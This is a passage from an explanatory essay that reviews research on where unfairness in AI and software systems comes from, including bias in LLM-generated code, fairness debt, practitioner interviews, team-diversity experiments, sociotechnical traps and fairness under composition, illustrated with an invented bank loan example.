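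Developers are more likely to ask for code that trains a model than for a list of if-statements. *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (Bui, Heilmann and colleagues, 2026) compared the two by testing ten language models, mostly open ones but also GPT-5 mini, on seven prediction tasks that included credit and employment. Each prompt listed relevant fields, protected attributes and a few nonsense fields such as favourite colour, and let the language model choose which to use. On average, a given protected attribute appeared in about 59 percent of the if-statement programs and about 88 percent of those that trained a model. The language models could tell useful fields from useless ones. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, kept 89 percent of the protected attributes but only 11 percent of the nonsense fields.

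Bui and colleagues measured which fields the code used, not whether its decisions were unfair. Whether a model trained with race as an input treats racial groups differently depends on the data, and leaving race out wouldn't remove proxies for it. The result is still worrying, because a reviewer who would object to a line of code refusing loans to women could easily miss "sex" in a list of twelve column names.

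Newer models often reason in writing before they answer, which might give them a chance to notice such problems. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) had nine open models write programs that score job candidates, college applicants and patients. They used a tool to look for rules that add or subtract points based on a protected attribute. On average, it found such rules in 64 percent of the programs written without reasoning and 40 percent of those written with it. Qwen3-32B had the lowest rate with reasoning, 7 percent, down from 56 percent without it.

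However, most of this improvement came from models whose code got worse. In four of the nine models, including Qwen3-32B, scores on a standard code-quality checker fell by about a quarter or more. The average share of biased programs fell from 68 to 21 percent in those four, but only from 61 to 56 percent in the other five. A program with no working scoring rules counts as unbiased, so some of the apparent gain may come from programs that do less. Reasoning about fairness also didn't always prevent biased code. One model's reasoning included a reminder not to disadvantage certain groups, but the model then wrote a rule that gave an extra point to anyone who was male or from a minority.

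Gupta and colleagues studied a different kind of unfairness, one that disadvantages the developer. They gave two models purely technical programming problems along with a description of the developer's nationality, gender and experience, and collected more than 35,000 programs. With these descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of correct answers was 1.5 percentage points lower on average, while GPT-OSS-120B's was higher for every description.

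None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so their rates may not apply to the code that a bank's developers get today.

### The choices behind the data

People choose the data and models that get blamed for unfairness. Someone decided that the hospital algorithm should predict cost. The bank had no well-specified fairness requirements, and someone there included time in the current job among the fields, trained the model on 10,000 loans without asking how many came from group B, and told the algorithm to minimise mistakes overall. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* argues that accounts blaming biased data or flawed algorithms overlook a frequent cause of unfairness, the lack of such requirements.

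Defenders of the data view can rightly point out that careful choices won't remove every gap, because people can choose only from what exists. No choice of fields will give two groups the same wealth, and a bank can't collect repayment records for loans it never made. But the experiments with generated code suggest that choices matter a great deal. Bui and colleagues gave the same models different instructions, and the table shows how often a protected attribute ended up in the programs that train a model.

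| Instruction about fairness | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 79% |
| Avoid biased code | 86% | 74% |
| Do not use sensitive attributes | 57% | 38% |
| Do not use race, sex, age and other fields listed by name | 4% | 3% |

A general request for fairness had almost no effect, while a list of forbidden fields nearly solved this part of the problem. Rabbi and colleagues found something similar with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They set up several copies of the model as a development team, with roles such as architect and tester. Telling every copy to be fair produced more bias than giving no fairness instruction. In a different set-up, a separate step sorted each task's fields into those the program needed and those it must not use before any coding began, and a reviewer then checked the code against that list. This set-up produced 65 percent fewer biased programs than a single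 copy working alone.

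## The view that unfairness comes from working practices and teams

The people who choose a bank's data and models work under deadlines, often alongside colleagues from similar backgrounds. De Souza Santos and colleagues treat these conditions as sources of unfairness in their own right. Their 2024 paper on fairness debt is a scoping review, which maps existing research on a topic. They searched leading software engineering conferences and journals from 2014 to 2023 by hand and found 39 studies of software fairness, the earliest from 2017. From these they identified eight root causes of unfairness: cognitive, design, historical, model, requirements, societal, testing and training bias.

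### Eight root causes

Training bias and model bias are the main faults in the data view. The other six have more to do with people and how they work. The table gives an invented example of each at the bank.

| Root cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Cognitive bias | A developer who has always had a permanent job assumes that people who change jobs often are unreliable. |
| Design bias | The loan officer's screen shows the score in large type, but an applicant's explanation of short contracts is two clicks away. |
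| Historical bias | The team copies a rule from the bank's old system that requires three years at one address. |
| Requirements bias | An analyst asks branch managers what the software should do, but doesn't ask any contract workers. |
| Societal bias | The bank recruits developers from a few universities that admit hardly anyone from group B. |
| Testing bias | Every made-up applicant that the testers use has a permanent job. |

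These causes overlap. In the earlier example, a model learned to refuse anyone who had recently changed jobs. A data scientist would blame training bias, because there were few records from group B. But the developer's assumption could explain why nobody questioned the field, and the analyst's narrow choice of interviews could explain why nobody knew about short contracts. The testers' made-up applicants could explain why nobody noticed the refusals before release. Fixing any one of these might have prevented the harm, so a bank can use the list as a checklist but not to decide how to divide up the blame.

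The review also doesn't establish how much harm each cause does. De Souza Santos and colleagues recorded the causes that researchers mentioned, and 15 of the 39 studies gave no concrete example of the discrimination they were meant to address.

### Fairness as a debt

The name "fairness debt" comes from technical debt, an established idea in software engineering. A team takes on technical debt when it uses a shortcut that makes later work harder. For example, programmers in a hurry might copy the same calculation into five parts of the bank's system. The principal is the work needed to fix the shortcut, in this case by merging the five copies into one. The interest is the extra work the team does until then, because it has to make every change five times. De Souza Santos and colleagues cite research that puts the effort wasted on such interest at 25 percent of all development work. Technical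 debt can still be worth taking on, because an early release may earn more than the extra work costs.

They define fairness debt similarly, as design, implementation or management choices that bring short-term benefits but can make later changes "costly or unfeasible", with significant effects on society. Addressing it might involve auditing the software for bias, improving the data or training the staff.

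Suppose the bank skips a comparison of refusals between groups A and B so that it can release its software a month early. The principal is what the bank will have to spend later on finding out which group its applicants belong to, retraining the model and testing it again. The interest is the harm done in the meantime. For every 2,000 applications, the bank turns away 150 good borrowers in group B. At group A's rate of wrongful refusals it would turn away 60, so 90 extra people are denied a loan. If the bank receives 2,000 applications a month and takes a year to fix the problem, that adds up to 1,080 people.

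Those 1,080 people did not take the shortcut that created the fairness debt. A team with technical debt suffers from its own shortcuts, which gives it a reason to be careful. With fairness debt, the bank gets the early release and its applicants suffer most of the harm, so fairness debt is more like pollution than a loan. Fixing the software also does not undo all of the harm. Merging the five copies of the calculation removes the technical debt, but after the bank fixes its model and stops refusing good borrowers unnecessarily, the people it has already refused have still missed the chance to buy a house or start a business.

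The debt metaphor also suggests that somebody decided to borrow. That fits the skipped comparison, but it fits much less well when a developer has never thought about contract work, because the developer gained nothing in the short term from not knowing. A country's unequal universities are not a shortcut that the bank's team took, either. De Souza Santos and colleagues count cognitive and societal bias among the causes of fairness debt, but their definition requires a short-term benefit that may not exist in those cases.

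The term could still be useful in practice. Many engineers already keep lists of technical debt and argue with managers for time to deal with it. They could add "We have not compared refusals by group" to the same list, where a manager would at least have to see it.

The size of a given fairness debt would be harder to measure. De Souza Santos and colleagues had no measure for it in 2024 and left developing one to future work. The bank could start by counting the extra wrongful refusals each month, as in the calculation above. But it would have to estimate which refused applicants would have repaid, and agree that wrongful refusals are the right thing to count. The result also couldn't be added to other kinds of harm, such as the harm caused by a face-recognition system that works badly for people with dark skin.

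Later that year, de Souza Santos, de Lima and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminary Insights on Industry Practices for Addressing Fairness Debt*, asked 22 professionals on four AI projects how they spot bias and what they do about it. The professionals had noticed outputs that didn't match reality, uneven performance between groups, and skewed training data. One realised that a model recognised only actions performed by white people. They responded by adding data, adjusting models, reviewing ethical questions and making teams more diverse. One also described a form of crisis management, "making it very clear that the solution is in development", which warns users about the problem but doesn't fix it. The interviews produced a list of practices, but no way to tell whether a team's fairness debt is growing or shrinking.

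### What 26 practitioners said

For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people about AI projects in 23 countries. The participants averaged about four and a half years of experience. The recruitment messages didn't mention fairness, so the study probably attracted fewer fairness enthusiasts than it would have if they had.

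When asked what fairness meant, 12 people talked about the quality and balance of data, 10 about how the model behaves, and 4 about ethics. Some gave more than one kind of answer. A project manager called data "the backbone of the project". A machine-learning engineer said a model should stay fair whether or not its inputs include sensitive fields. A developer who saw fairness as an ethical matter had no way to quantify it. The most common answer matched the data view, even though the interviewers were interested in how people work.

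Some participants confused fairness with accuracy. One researcher said of a Covid-19 dataset that "if accuracy is greater than 80%, then the model is fair". By that standard the bank's model, which is 82 percent accurate, is fair despite its unequal refusals. Another participant said he had never heard of fairness before. The interviewers explained the idea to people who didn't know it, using the example of a system that favours the wealthy. That explanation may have strongly influenced some of the later answers.

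Some of what participants called fairness had little to do with treating people equally. One participant had written a requirement that a model predict traffic consistently "across all road types", and another wanted equal performance in different weather conditions. These requirements are sensible, but most engineers would classify them as reliability requirements.

Only two or three of the 26 participants used explicit fairness measures, according to the two slightly different sets of counts that Boufaied and colleagues give. The others relied on general measures such as accuracy, or did little or no checking. Eleven said they had no technique for promoting fairness.

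Participants also tended to put other goals ahead of fairness, which one called "a cherry on top of the cake". Sixteen left fairness out of decisions about performance, usability and deadlines, six treated it as negotiable, and four as a core value. When choosing between fairness and missing features, 16 put the features first, five put fairness first or gave both equal weight, three ignored fairness, and two said it depended on the feature.

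The earlier survey of 117 practitioners also found that fairness usually ranked below qualities such as accuracy and security. The interviews partly explain why. One developer said that "we didn't have a requirement for fairness, so there wasn't a trade off". A data science manager said that fairness would lose priority unless somebody framed it as a product requirement. This manager had some of the best practices in the study, including planning templates that put fairness on the agenda and "model cards", short documents about a model with results broken down by gender, age and region. Yet the manager, like others, said that fairness gave way to deadlines, so good documentation apparently isn't enough if nobody has the authority to delay a release.

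Another participant, a computer vision engineer, came closest to taking on fairness debt openly, by choosing to deliver on time but tell the supervisor or customer which fairness issues remained.

The figure of 16 out of 26 is not a sound estimate for banks, because several participants worked on things like wireless communication and remote sensing, where a model may seldom make decisions about people. Boufaied and colleagues found no meaningful differences between roles, levels of seniority or regions, and suggest that the weaknesses are structural and industry-wide. But only six of the participants had more than five years of experience, so the study could have missed even quite large differences between junior and senior staff.

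### How a concern gets lost between roles

Ten of the 26 said that their organisations had no official documentation of fairness requirements. One explained that everything went through internal meetings. A spoken agreement may be enough for four people who share an office and do everything together, but it is much less reliable when one person gathers the requirements, another builds the model and a third tests it. One researcher described a chain from project manager to team lead to developers, designers and testers.

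Suppose an analyst at the bank hears from a local charity that many people in group B work on short contracts, and worries that the software will penalise them. The analyst raises this at a meeting, where everyone agrees to be careful. The project manager then adds "Use employment data responsibly" to the team's task list. The data scientist, who missed the meeting, thinks this is about privacy and limits who can open the employment records. The tester's checklist requires 80 percent accuracy but no comparison between groups, and the tester passes the model. After release, contract workers complain to different branches, and no branch receives enough complaints to see a pattern.

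In this example, the concern was lost although nobody decided to drop it. The project manager left out the reason for the task and the people it was about, so the data scientist and the tester had no way to recover either. Writing down the task was not enough, because the note also needed to mention contract workers and what might happen to them.

This example is a plausible reconstruction, because Boufaied and colleagues didn't follow a real requirement from one role to the next. Their participants did describe the conditions it relies on, though. Besides the missing documents, one participant said that fairness had different meanings across the team. Leaders also had little involvement, so an engineer who is unsure what a requirement means may have nobody senior to ask. Only four participants mentioned managers or other leaders as people who interpret fairness requirements, compared with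 nine who mentioned technical staff and experts in the field of application.

### Whether diverse teams notice more

If unexamined assumptions cause unfairness, a team whose members have had different experiences might catch more of them. At the bank, a developer who had once worked on short contracts might have questioned the field for time in the current job.

Many professionals believe that unfairness comes from working practices and teams. De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026), in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, interviewed 25 people at a large software company that operates in Brazil and Portugal. They identified six roles for diversity, including spotting bias, bringing empathy to the work and making decisions more participatory. The company's projects covered education, energy, accessibility and facial recognition, as did the four projects in the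 2024 interviews about fairness debt, so the two studies probably drew on the same teams and shouldn't count as independent evidence. Both also rely on what people said about diversity, not on a comparison of software produced by different teams.

In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) tried to test the idea with an experiment. They randomly assigned 54 software engineering and computer science students to 27 pairs. Each pair had about an hour to set priorities for a fictional lender that wanted to use AI to assess credit risk and approve loans.

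The pairs worked from 24 user stories, which are short requirements of the form "As a (role), I want (feature) so that (benefit)". Eight would promote fairness, such as one about considering other evidence for customers with little credit history. Eight risked unfairness, such as one about flagging applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny. The remaining eight were neutral, such as one about automating document checks. Three reviewers had agreed on these categories in advance, but the students didn't see them. The pairs rated each story from 1 (very low priority or "do not implement") to 4 (high priority).

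The students filled in a private form about themselves only after the task. Magalhães and colleagues then classed 13 pairs as LGBTQ-diverse because at least one student identified as LGBTQIA+. In the other 14 pairs, both students identified as heterosexual. The table shows the average number of stories per pair.

| Choice | LGBTQ-diverse pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness-promoting stories rated 4 (out of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
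| Fairness-promoting stories rated 2 or 3 (out of 8) | 5.54 | 5.00 |
| Risky stories rated 1 (out of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Risky stories rated 2 or 3 (out of 8) | 1.31 | 2.29 |
| Fair choices in total: promoting stories rated 4 plus risky stories rated 1 (out of 16) | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Errors: promoting stories rated 1 plus risky stories rated 4 (out of 16) | 2.15 | 2.29 |

On average, the LGBTQ-diverse pairs rejected about one more risky story than the other pairs did, while the other pairs gave top priority to about 0.5 more stories that would promote fairness. Which group did better depends on whether blocking harmful features matters more than pushing for helpful ones. When Magalhães and colleagues added the two counts together, the difference between the groups shrank to less than half a story out of 16.

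The difference in errors is even smaller, with 28 among the 13 LGBTQ-diverse pairs and 32 among the other 14. But if every pair rated every story, the other rows of the table imply 29 and 31 errors, or nearly equal rates of 2.23 and 2.21 per pair. By the same arithmetic, both groups gave top priority to between 1.4 and 1.5 risky stories per pair. So the LGBTQ-diverse pairs were no less likely to approve a risky story outright, but they were more likely to reject one that the other pairs gave a middle rating.

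Magalhães and colleagues didn't run an inferential test to estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap of a given size, because they thought the sample was too small. They still describe the difference in errors as "not statistically significant", which they could know only from such a test. The gap in rejected risky stories is about 13 ratings across 14 pairs, and two pairs that rejected almost nothing could account for most of it.

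Sorting the pairs afterwards causes further problems. The form also asked about gender, race, disability, neurodivergence and socioeconomic background, and Magalhães and colleagues chose sexual orientation because it gave them two groups of similar size. That is a reasonable choice, and there were good ethical reasons not to ask students about their sexuality before pairing them. But the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how many women they included. A pair of gay students would also count as "diverse", so the experiment compares pairs with and without an LGBTQ member, rather than mixed pairs with uniform ones. And since nobody rated the stories alone first, there is no way to tell whether any difference came from working together or from one student's own views.

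In their written explanations, LGBTQ-diverse pairs focused more on inclusion and discrimination, while the other pairs more often weighed fairness against the value of the project. However, one LGBTQ-diverse pair wrote about reducing the bank's risks and increasing its profit. Four of the other pairs preferred not to comment on how they made their decisions, which left fewer explanations to compare.

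The claim in the title, that team diversity promotes software fairness, is therefore based on about one extra rejected story per pair, a slightly higher total score and a difference in how the pairs explained themselves. The students only ranked a list and nobody built the software, so the experiment can't show whether it would have treated applicants more fairly. The results are a good reason to run a larger experiment, but they aren't enough to support the title's claim.

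### An experiment with biased data and 400 engineers

A much larger experiment compared the influence of data with that of programmers. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 machine-learning engineers each write an algorithm to predict people's maths scores from the kind of information found on a job application. Most of the engineers were attending a bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was graded homework, and 60 were freelancers. The data came from an OECD survey of adult skills. Each engineer applied the finished algorithm to 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew, which produced 8.2 million predictions.

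The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to one of four conditions:

| Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|
| Unrepresentative | None |
| Representative | None |
| Unrepresentative | A reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Unrepresentative | The reminder and a short technical guide to correcting unrepresentative samples |

According to the plan that Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) registered for the experiment, the selection of people in the unrepresentative data was biased against women. They also varied the incentives within each condition, so that some students needed a higher accuracy than others to pass and some could earn more extra credit. To check for discrimination, they had the algorithms assess pairs of candidates identical except for gender.

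Cowgill and colleagues concluded that biased predictions came mostly from biased training data. A third of the benefit of better data came through the engineers' own effort, which is the only effect size their four-page summary gives. Engineers with representative data spent more hours on their algorithms and responded more strongly to incentives, probably because an extra hour of work achieved more.

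The engineers' own characteristics seemed to matter less. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, minorities, or people who scored low on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code. VentureBeat covered the experiment under the headline *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, although the article reported that individuals were about equally biased. The finding is weaker for some minorities than for women, because only about 5 percent of the engineers, roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino.

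Diversity did help in another way. Two men's prediction errors were more likely to be similar than a man's and a woman's. Suppose an applicant's real score is 250. If two men predict 270 and 266, their average is 268, which is about as far off as either prediction. If a man predicts 270 and a woman predicts 238, their errors partly cancel and the average is 254. Errors won't always cancel this well, but averaging works better the less similar they are. This argument for mixed teams doesn't assume that anyone is less prejudiced than anyone else. However, it is mainly about accuracy, and it assumes that the team combines its members' predictions instead of letting one person write the model.

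The reminder made predictions more accurate, mostly by making them less scattered rather than less biased. For instance, if a group's real scores average 260, an algorithm might predict an average of 250 both before and after the reminder. The individual predictions would be closer to the real scores afterwards, but their average would still be ten points too low.

Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most engineers didn't follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. Understanding wasn't randomly assigned, so the engineers who understood the guide may simply have been more skilled. A bank that sends its developers a document about fairness may achieve very little unless somebody checks that they can use it.

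This is better evidence than the interviews or the student pairs, because Cowgill and colleagues assigned the conditions at random and compared the predictions with real scores. It counts strongly against the idea that unfair software comes mainly from prejudiced programmers.

The experiment by Cowgill and colleagues counts much less against the idea that unfairness comes from working practices. The researchers decided what the algorithms should predict, supplied the data and chose the people to test them on. Each participant worked alone, with no analyst to consult and no tester to satisfy. At the bank, these decisions and exchanges with colleagues are some of the main points where a team can make or correct mistakes. At a real company, somebody would also have had to accept the unrepresentative data. Cowgill and colleagues treat the problem as a property of the data, but de Souza Santos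 and colleagues might call it a failure of design or testing.

### Counting the causes that people write about

Causes can also be compared by how often people mention them. In *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025) studied grey literature, meaning documents outside academic publishing, such as blog posts, reports and technical articles. From 400 search results, they kept 65 documents and found 231 passages about why AI systems violate fairness requirements. The table compares their five most common causes with the causes in the scoping review, where one study can count under several causes.

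| Cause | Scoping review (studies out of 39) | Grey literature (passages out of 231) |
|---|---|---|
| Data and training | 10 | 112 |
| Past events and old data | 3 | Included under data |
| Model | 9 | 48 |
| Software design | 14 | No separate category |
| Human judgement | 5 | 28 |
| Requirements | 3 | No separate category |
| Testing and evaluation | 3 | 8 |
| Society | 2 | 7 |

In the grey literature, data accounts for nearly half of the passages and human judgement for about an eighth. In the scoping review, design ranks first, ahead of training data. This difference may arise because De Souza Santos and colleagues searched only software engineering publications, whose authors would naturally pay attention to design.

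The categories also affect the result. Nguyen and colleagues put labelling errors under data but subjective labelling under human judgement. If a loan officer marks a borrower as "unreliable" because of an accent, the label is both a fault in the data and a human judgement, so whoever sorts the passages has to choose between the two categories. Their human judgement category also covers both a lack of diversity in teams and excessive reliance on AI, which have little in common apart from involving people.

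More fundamentally, both counts measure what writers pay attention to, not how much harm each cause does. Fifty blog posts about Amazon's recruitment software would add fifty mentions of biased data but describe only one system. Outsiders can see a skewed dataset or a biased result more easily than what a team failed to discuss, so a requirement that nobody wrote is unlikely to attract even one post. The counts may therefore understate the importance of working practices, although nobody can tell by how much.

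The counts also don't come from independent groups. Ronnie de Souza Santos of the University of Calgary worked on the scoping review, the grey-literature study, all three sets of interviews and the experiment with student pairs. That doesn't make the findings wrong, but their agreement is less persuasive than if separate groups had reached the same conclusions.

The grey literature is perhaps more useful for showing what people propose to do. Of 202 passages about managing fairness, 55 were about training models and reducing bias in them, while 14 were about requirements and policy. If working practices are an important cause, most of this advice comes too late in the process.

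### An experiment that could compare data with practices

In a better test, whole teams would build a loan system. Each team might consist of an analyst, a data scientist, a programmer and a tester. Researchers would randomly give half the teams old loan records with too few people from group B, and the other half representative records. Within each half, they would let some teams work as usual and require others to write a fairness requirement, pass it on in writing and test the finished system against it. All teams would choose their own fields and cut-offs and could spend part of their budget on more data.

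The researchers would then run every finished system on the same applicants and compare the rates of wrongful refusals in groups A and B. To know who would have repaid, they could use simulated applicants or find a lender willing to approve everyone for a trial period.

Suppose the teams with poor records and ordinary practices produce a gap of 15 percentage points. If data matter most, representative records might cut the gap to 4 points, while better practices alone would leave it at 13. If practices matter most, the results would be reversed. But better practices might also cut the gap to 4 points because the teams noticed what was wrong with their records and bought more. The practices would then have worked by improving the data, and there would be little point in arguing over which was the real cause.

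Such an experiment would be expensive. A hundred teams of four would take as many engineers as Cowgill and colleagues recruited but yield only a hundred systems, or 25 for each combination of records and practices. Testing the effect of diversity as well would require more teams, and members willing to disclose personal characteristics before the researchers formed the teams.

Even then, the experiment couldn't show that data causes a fixed share of unfairness, because that share would depend on how bad the records were. With 10 borrowers from group B instead of 1,000, data would look far more important. A bank would learn more by measuring how much each improvement narrows the gap and what it costs.

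## The view that fairness cannot be judged from the software alone

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that fairness and justice are "properties of social and legal systems like employment and criminal justice", and that a model is only one part of such a system. They would therefore object to calling the bank's new model fair even if its loan records were representative, its code had no errors, its developers had spoken to contract workers, and it wrongly refused 10 percent of good borrowers in each group.

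The model approves 720 of the 800 good borrowers in group A and 540 of the 600 in group B. Suppose the bank's loan officers distrust short contracts and overrule 40 of those approvals in group A and 90 in group B. The bank now turns away 120 good borrowers in group A (15 percent) and 150 in group B (25 percent). Group B is back where it started, but an auditor who tested only the model would find nothing wrong.

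Selbst and colleagues describe a similar problem in US courts, where software estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing. A vendor might guarantee that the racial disparity will be small if judges use certain score cut-offs. But judges don't consistently follow the scores, and if a judge overrules them more often in some kinds of case than in others, the guarantee may be worthless.

### Five traps

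Programmers routinely use abstraction, ignoring details that don't matter for the task. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness researchers often ignore details that matter, and they name five traps that result.

| Trap | Mistake | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out part of the system that produces the outcome | The team checks the model's approvals but not the loan officers' changes to them. |
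| Portability | Reusing a solution in a setting it doesn't suit | The bank buys a model built in a region where hardly anyone works on short contracts. |
| Formalism | Treating a formula as the whole meaning of fairness | Refusal rates match, but applicants get no reasons and have no way to appeal. |
| Ripple effect | Overlooking how people change their behaviour when the technology arrives | Loan officers stop discussing applicants' circumstances because they think the score is enough. |
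| Solutionism | Assuming that the best answer involves technology | The team keeps adjusting the model when small trial loans would show who repays. |

The ripple-effect example comes from Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the user guide to an open-source toolkit for measuring fairness.

Of the traps Selbst and colleagues describe, formalism most directly challenges the idea of a fairness requirement. They give three reasons why a formula can't capture fairness, one of which is that fairness depends on procedure. An employer who fires a woman because of her sex breaks the law, while one who fires her for another reason may not. A table of outcomes can't distinguish the two cases because she is fired in both.

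Fairness also depends on context, because the same kind of error deserves very different weight in different settings. An employer whose CV-screening software lets through a weak candidate wastes an hour on an interview, but a person whom a criminal court's software wrongly rates as dangerous may stay in jail. Finally, people disagree about what fairness means, and laws and social norms change as a result. A team that writes one definition into code takes a side in that disagreement, perhaps without telling anyone.

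The paper is a conceptual argument, so it doesn't show how often teams fall into these traps. Some look easier to avoid than others. A bank can escape the framing trap by measuring final decisions instead of scores. Solutionism is harder to avoid, because somebody has usually decided to build a system by the time a team writes its requirements. Selbst and colleagues recommend considering that trap first. Before it commissions risk software, for instance, a court system that wants fewer people in jail awaiting trial could consider releasing defendants charged with non-violent crimes.

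### How fair parts can make an unfair whole

Unfairness can also arise between pieces of software that are each fair. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved this mainly for individual fairness. Their definition uses a distance D(u, v), from 0 to 1, for how different two people u and v are in the respects relevant to a task. A system is fair if their chances of the favourable outcome, p(u) and p(v), differ by no more than that distance:

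|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

Two people who are equally qualified have a distance of 0, so they must have the same chance.

Dwork and Ilvento's main example is online advertising. Say an employer and a grocery-delivery firm compete for one advertising space. Ana and Ben are equally qualified for the job, and the employer bids to show its advert to each of them with probability 0.8. The grocery firm bids with probability 0.7 for Ana, who has just had a baby, and 0.2 for Ben. Each advertiser is fair by the standard of its own task. But if the grocery firm pays more, and so wins whenever both bid, Ana sees the job advert with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and Ben with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

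Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any two tasks with non-trivial distances, there are fair classifiers whose combination is unfair, whatever rule decides between competing bids. Their repair is to pick one advertiser at random and let only that one decide. If a coin toss picks the advertiser, Ana and Ben each have a 40 percent chance of seeing the job advert, but Ben's advertising space is empty half the time, up from 16 percent.

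Small differences can also accumulate. Suppose it is fair for two loan applicants' chances of approval to differ by up to 10 percentage points, and every bank gives one applicant a 20 percent chance and the other a 10 percent chance. If both apply to three banks that decide independently, their chances of getting at least one loan are about 49 and 27 percent. Each bank stays within the limit, but the gap that matters to the applicants is more than twice that.

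Unfairness can arise when data passes between components within a single bank. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* describes a bank that checks new customers for money-laundering risk. The software for this check uses nationality, place of birth and residency, which is lawful because regulations require such checks. The bank then feeds the resulting risk score into a second model that sets credit lines.

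Suppose two applicants have the same income, debts and payment history, but the money-laundering check gives one a risk score of 2 and the other a 7, entirely because of nationality. The credit model has learned to deduct points for high risk scores, perhaps because the bank used to freeze such customers' accounts during checks and they missed payments as a result. The first applicant gets a credit score of 620 and the second gets 580, so only the first meets the cut-off of 600. The bank has refused the second applicant because of nationality, even though the compliance department can confirm that its software uses nationality lawfully and the credit team can confirm that nationality isn't among its model's inputs.

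Something similar can happen when software and people share the work. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) constructs a case in which a fair model passes some decisions to a fair human expert and the combination is unfair. The table illustrates this with an invented example at the bank. It gives the number of good borrowers that the model and an officer would each wrongly refuse out of 100 in each group, half with simple applications and half with complicated ones.

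| | Group A, simple | Group A, complicated | Group B, simple | Group B, complicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Loan officer | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

Either the model or the officer, working alone, would refuse 10 good borrowers in each group. If the bank gives the simple applications to the model and the complicated ones to the officer, it refuses 10 good borrowers in group A and 20 in group B.

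Language models add more of these connections because developers often feed one model's output into another. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) warns that a combination of models may be unfair even if each model is guaranteed to be fair, although it also suggests that flexible models might eventually help correct such problems.

These results are strong evidence against certifying components one at a time. Dwork and Ilvento point out that parts that seem unfair can combine into a fair system, so a failed test of one component isn't conclusive either. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes that an analysis of bias has to cover the whole system, including its people and procedures. Fairness can still be measured. An engineer could find the bank's money-laundering problem by tracing where each field comes from, and the problem with shared work by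 counting final decisions.

### What a fairness metric leaves out

Even a test of the whole system needs something measurable. Fairlearn's guide draws on work by Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, who apply ideas about measurement from the social sciences. On this account, fairness is a construct, something that people can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can. Researchers likewise use household income to estimate socioeconomic status and exam results to estimate how good a teacher is. An approval rate is a similarly indirect measure of fairness.

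Social scientists have ways to check whether a measure captures what it should, and the bank could apply some of them to its rate of wrongful refusals:

- **Content:** Does the measure cover everything relevant? The bank could close the gap by offering $2,000 to people in group B who asked for $10,000, because the measure counts only approvals.
- **Agreement with other evidence:** If the gap is zero but most complaints still come from group B, the measure may be missing something, such as higher interest rates.
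- **Consequences:** What will people do because of the measure? A branch manager with a target to meet might discourage people in group B from applying, and the bank would never count them as refusals.

If this argument ruled out fairness metrics altogether, it would rule out usability metrics too. Engineers judge usability by how long people take to finish a task and how many mistakes they make, and those measures are also imperfect. The argument is a good reason to use several measures, to look for ways they could mislead, and to avoid writing "the system is fair" in a report when the evidence is only that two refusal rates match.

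### How engineers and the human sciences define fairness

Engineers have mostly studied the parts of fairness they can measure. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compared 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 studies from fields such as sociology, law and communication. All 45 engineering reviews defined fairness partly by how a system distributes its results. Nineteen also included how decisions are made, and 19 treated fairness as a formal property of the system. Only one listed interactional or informational fairness, which concern how people are treated and what they are told. Only two discussed eliciting fairness requirements.

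Twenty-three of the 25 studies in the human sciences described fairness as a product of history, power and inequality. Twenty criticised AI practitioners for failing to deal with the complexity of social life. Seven supported "ethical refusal", the position that some technologies, such as certain surveillance systems, can't be made fair and that people shouldn't build them.

The contrast is probably real, but the method exaggerates it. One criterion for including human-science studies was that they criticise engineers' approaches, so it isn't surprising that most did. The engineering sample also consisted of reviews, while the human-science sample consisted mostly of individual studies from a quicker search.

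One of Valença and de Souza Santos's examples is from Rio de Janeiro, where several Uber drivers were killed after navigation software sent them through areas controlled by militias. They say that no metric of fair outcomes captures how an algorithm interacts with local violence. That is true of metrics such as approval rates, but an engineer could still write a safety requirement to avoid those areas. People who live there might then be unable to get a ride, so someone would have to make the harder decision of how to balance drivers' safety against fairness to residents.

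### Why courts don't use a fixed metric

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell examined how European courts handle discrimination. EU law prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Courts decide case by case whom to compare, how large a disadvantage has to be and whether the justification is good enough, so no fixed metric can guarantee that a system complies.

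Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose that courts start from a standard statistical summary, which compares a group's share of the refusals with its share of the approvals. In the original loan example, group B makes up 500 of the 700 refused applicants (71 percent) but only 500 of the 1,300 approved ones (38 percent). The bank would repeat the comparison among people who are similar in some legitimate respect, such as income. A judge would still have to decide whether income is a legitimate basis for comparison and whether any remaining gap is acceptable.

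### The EU's rules on bias and sensitive data

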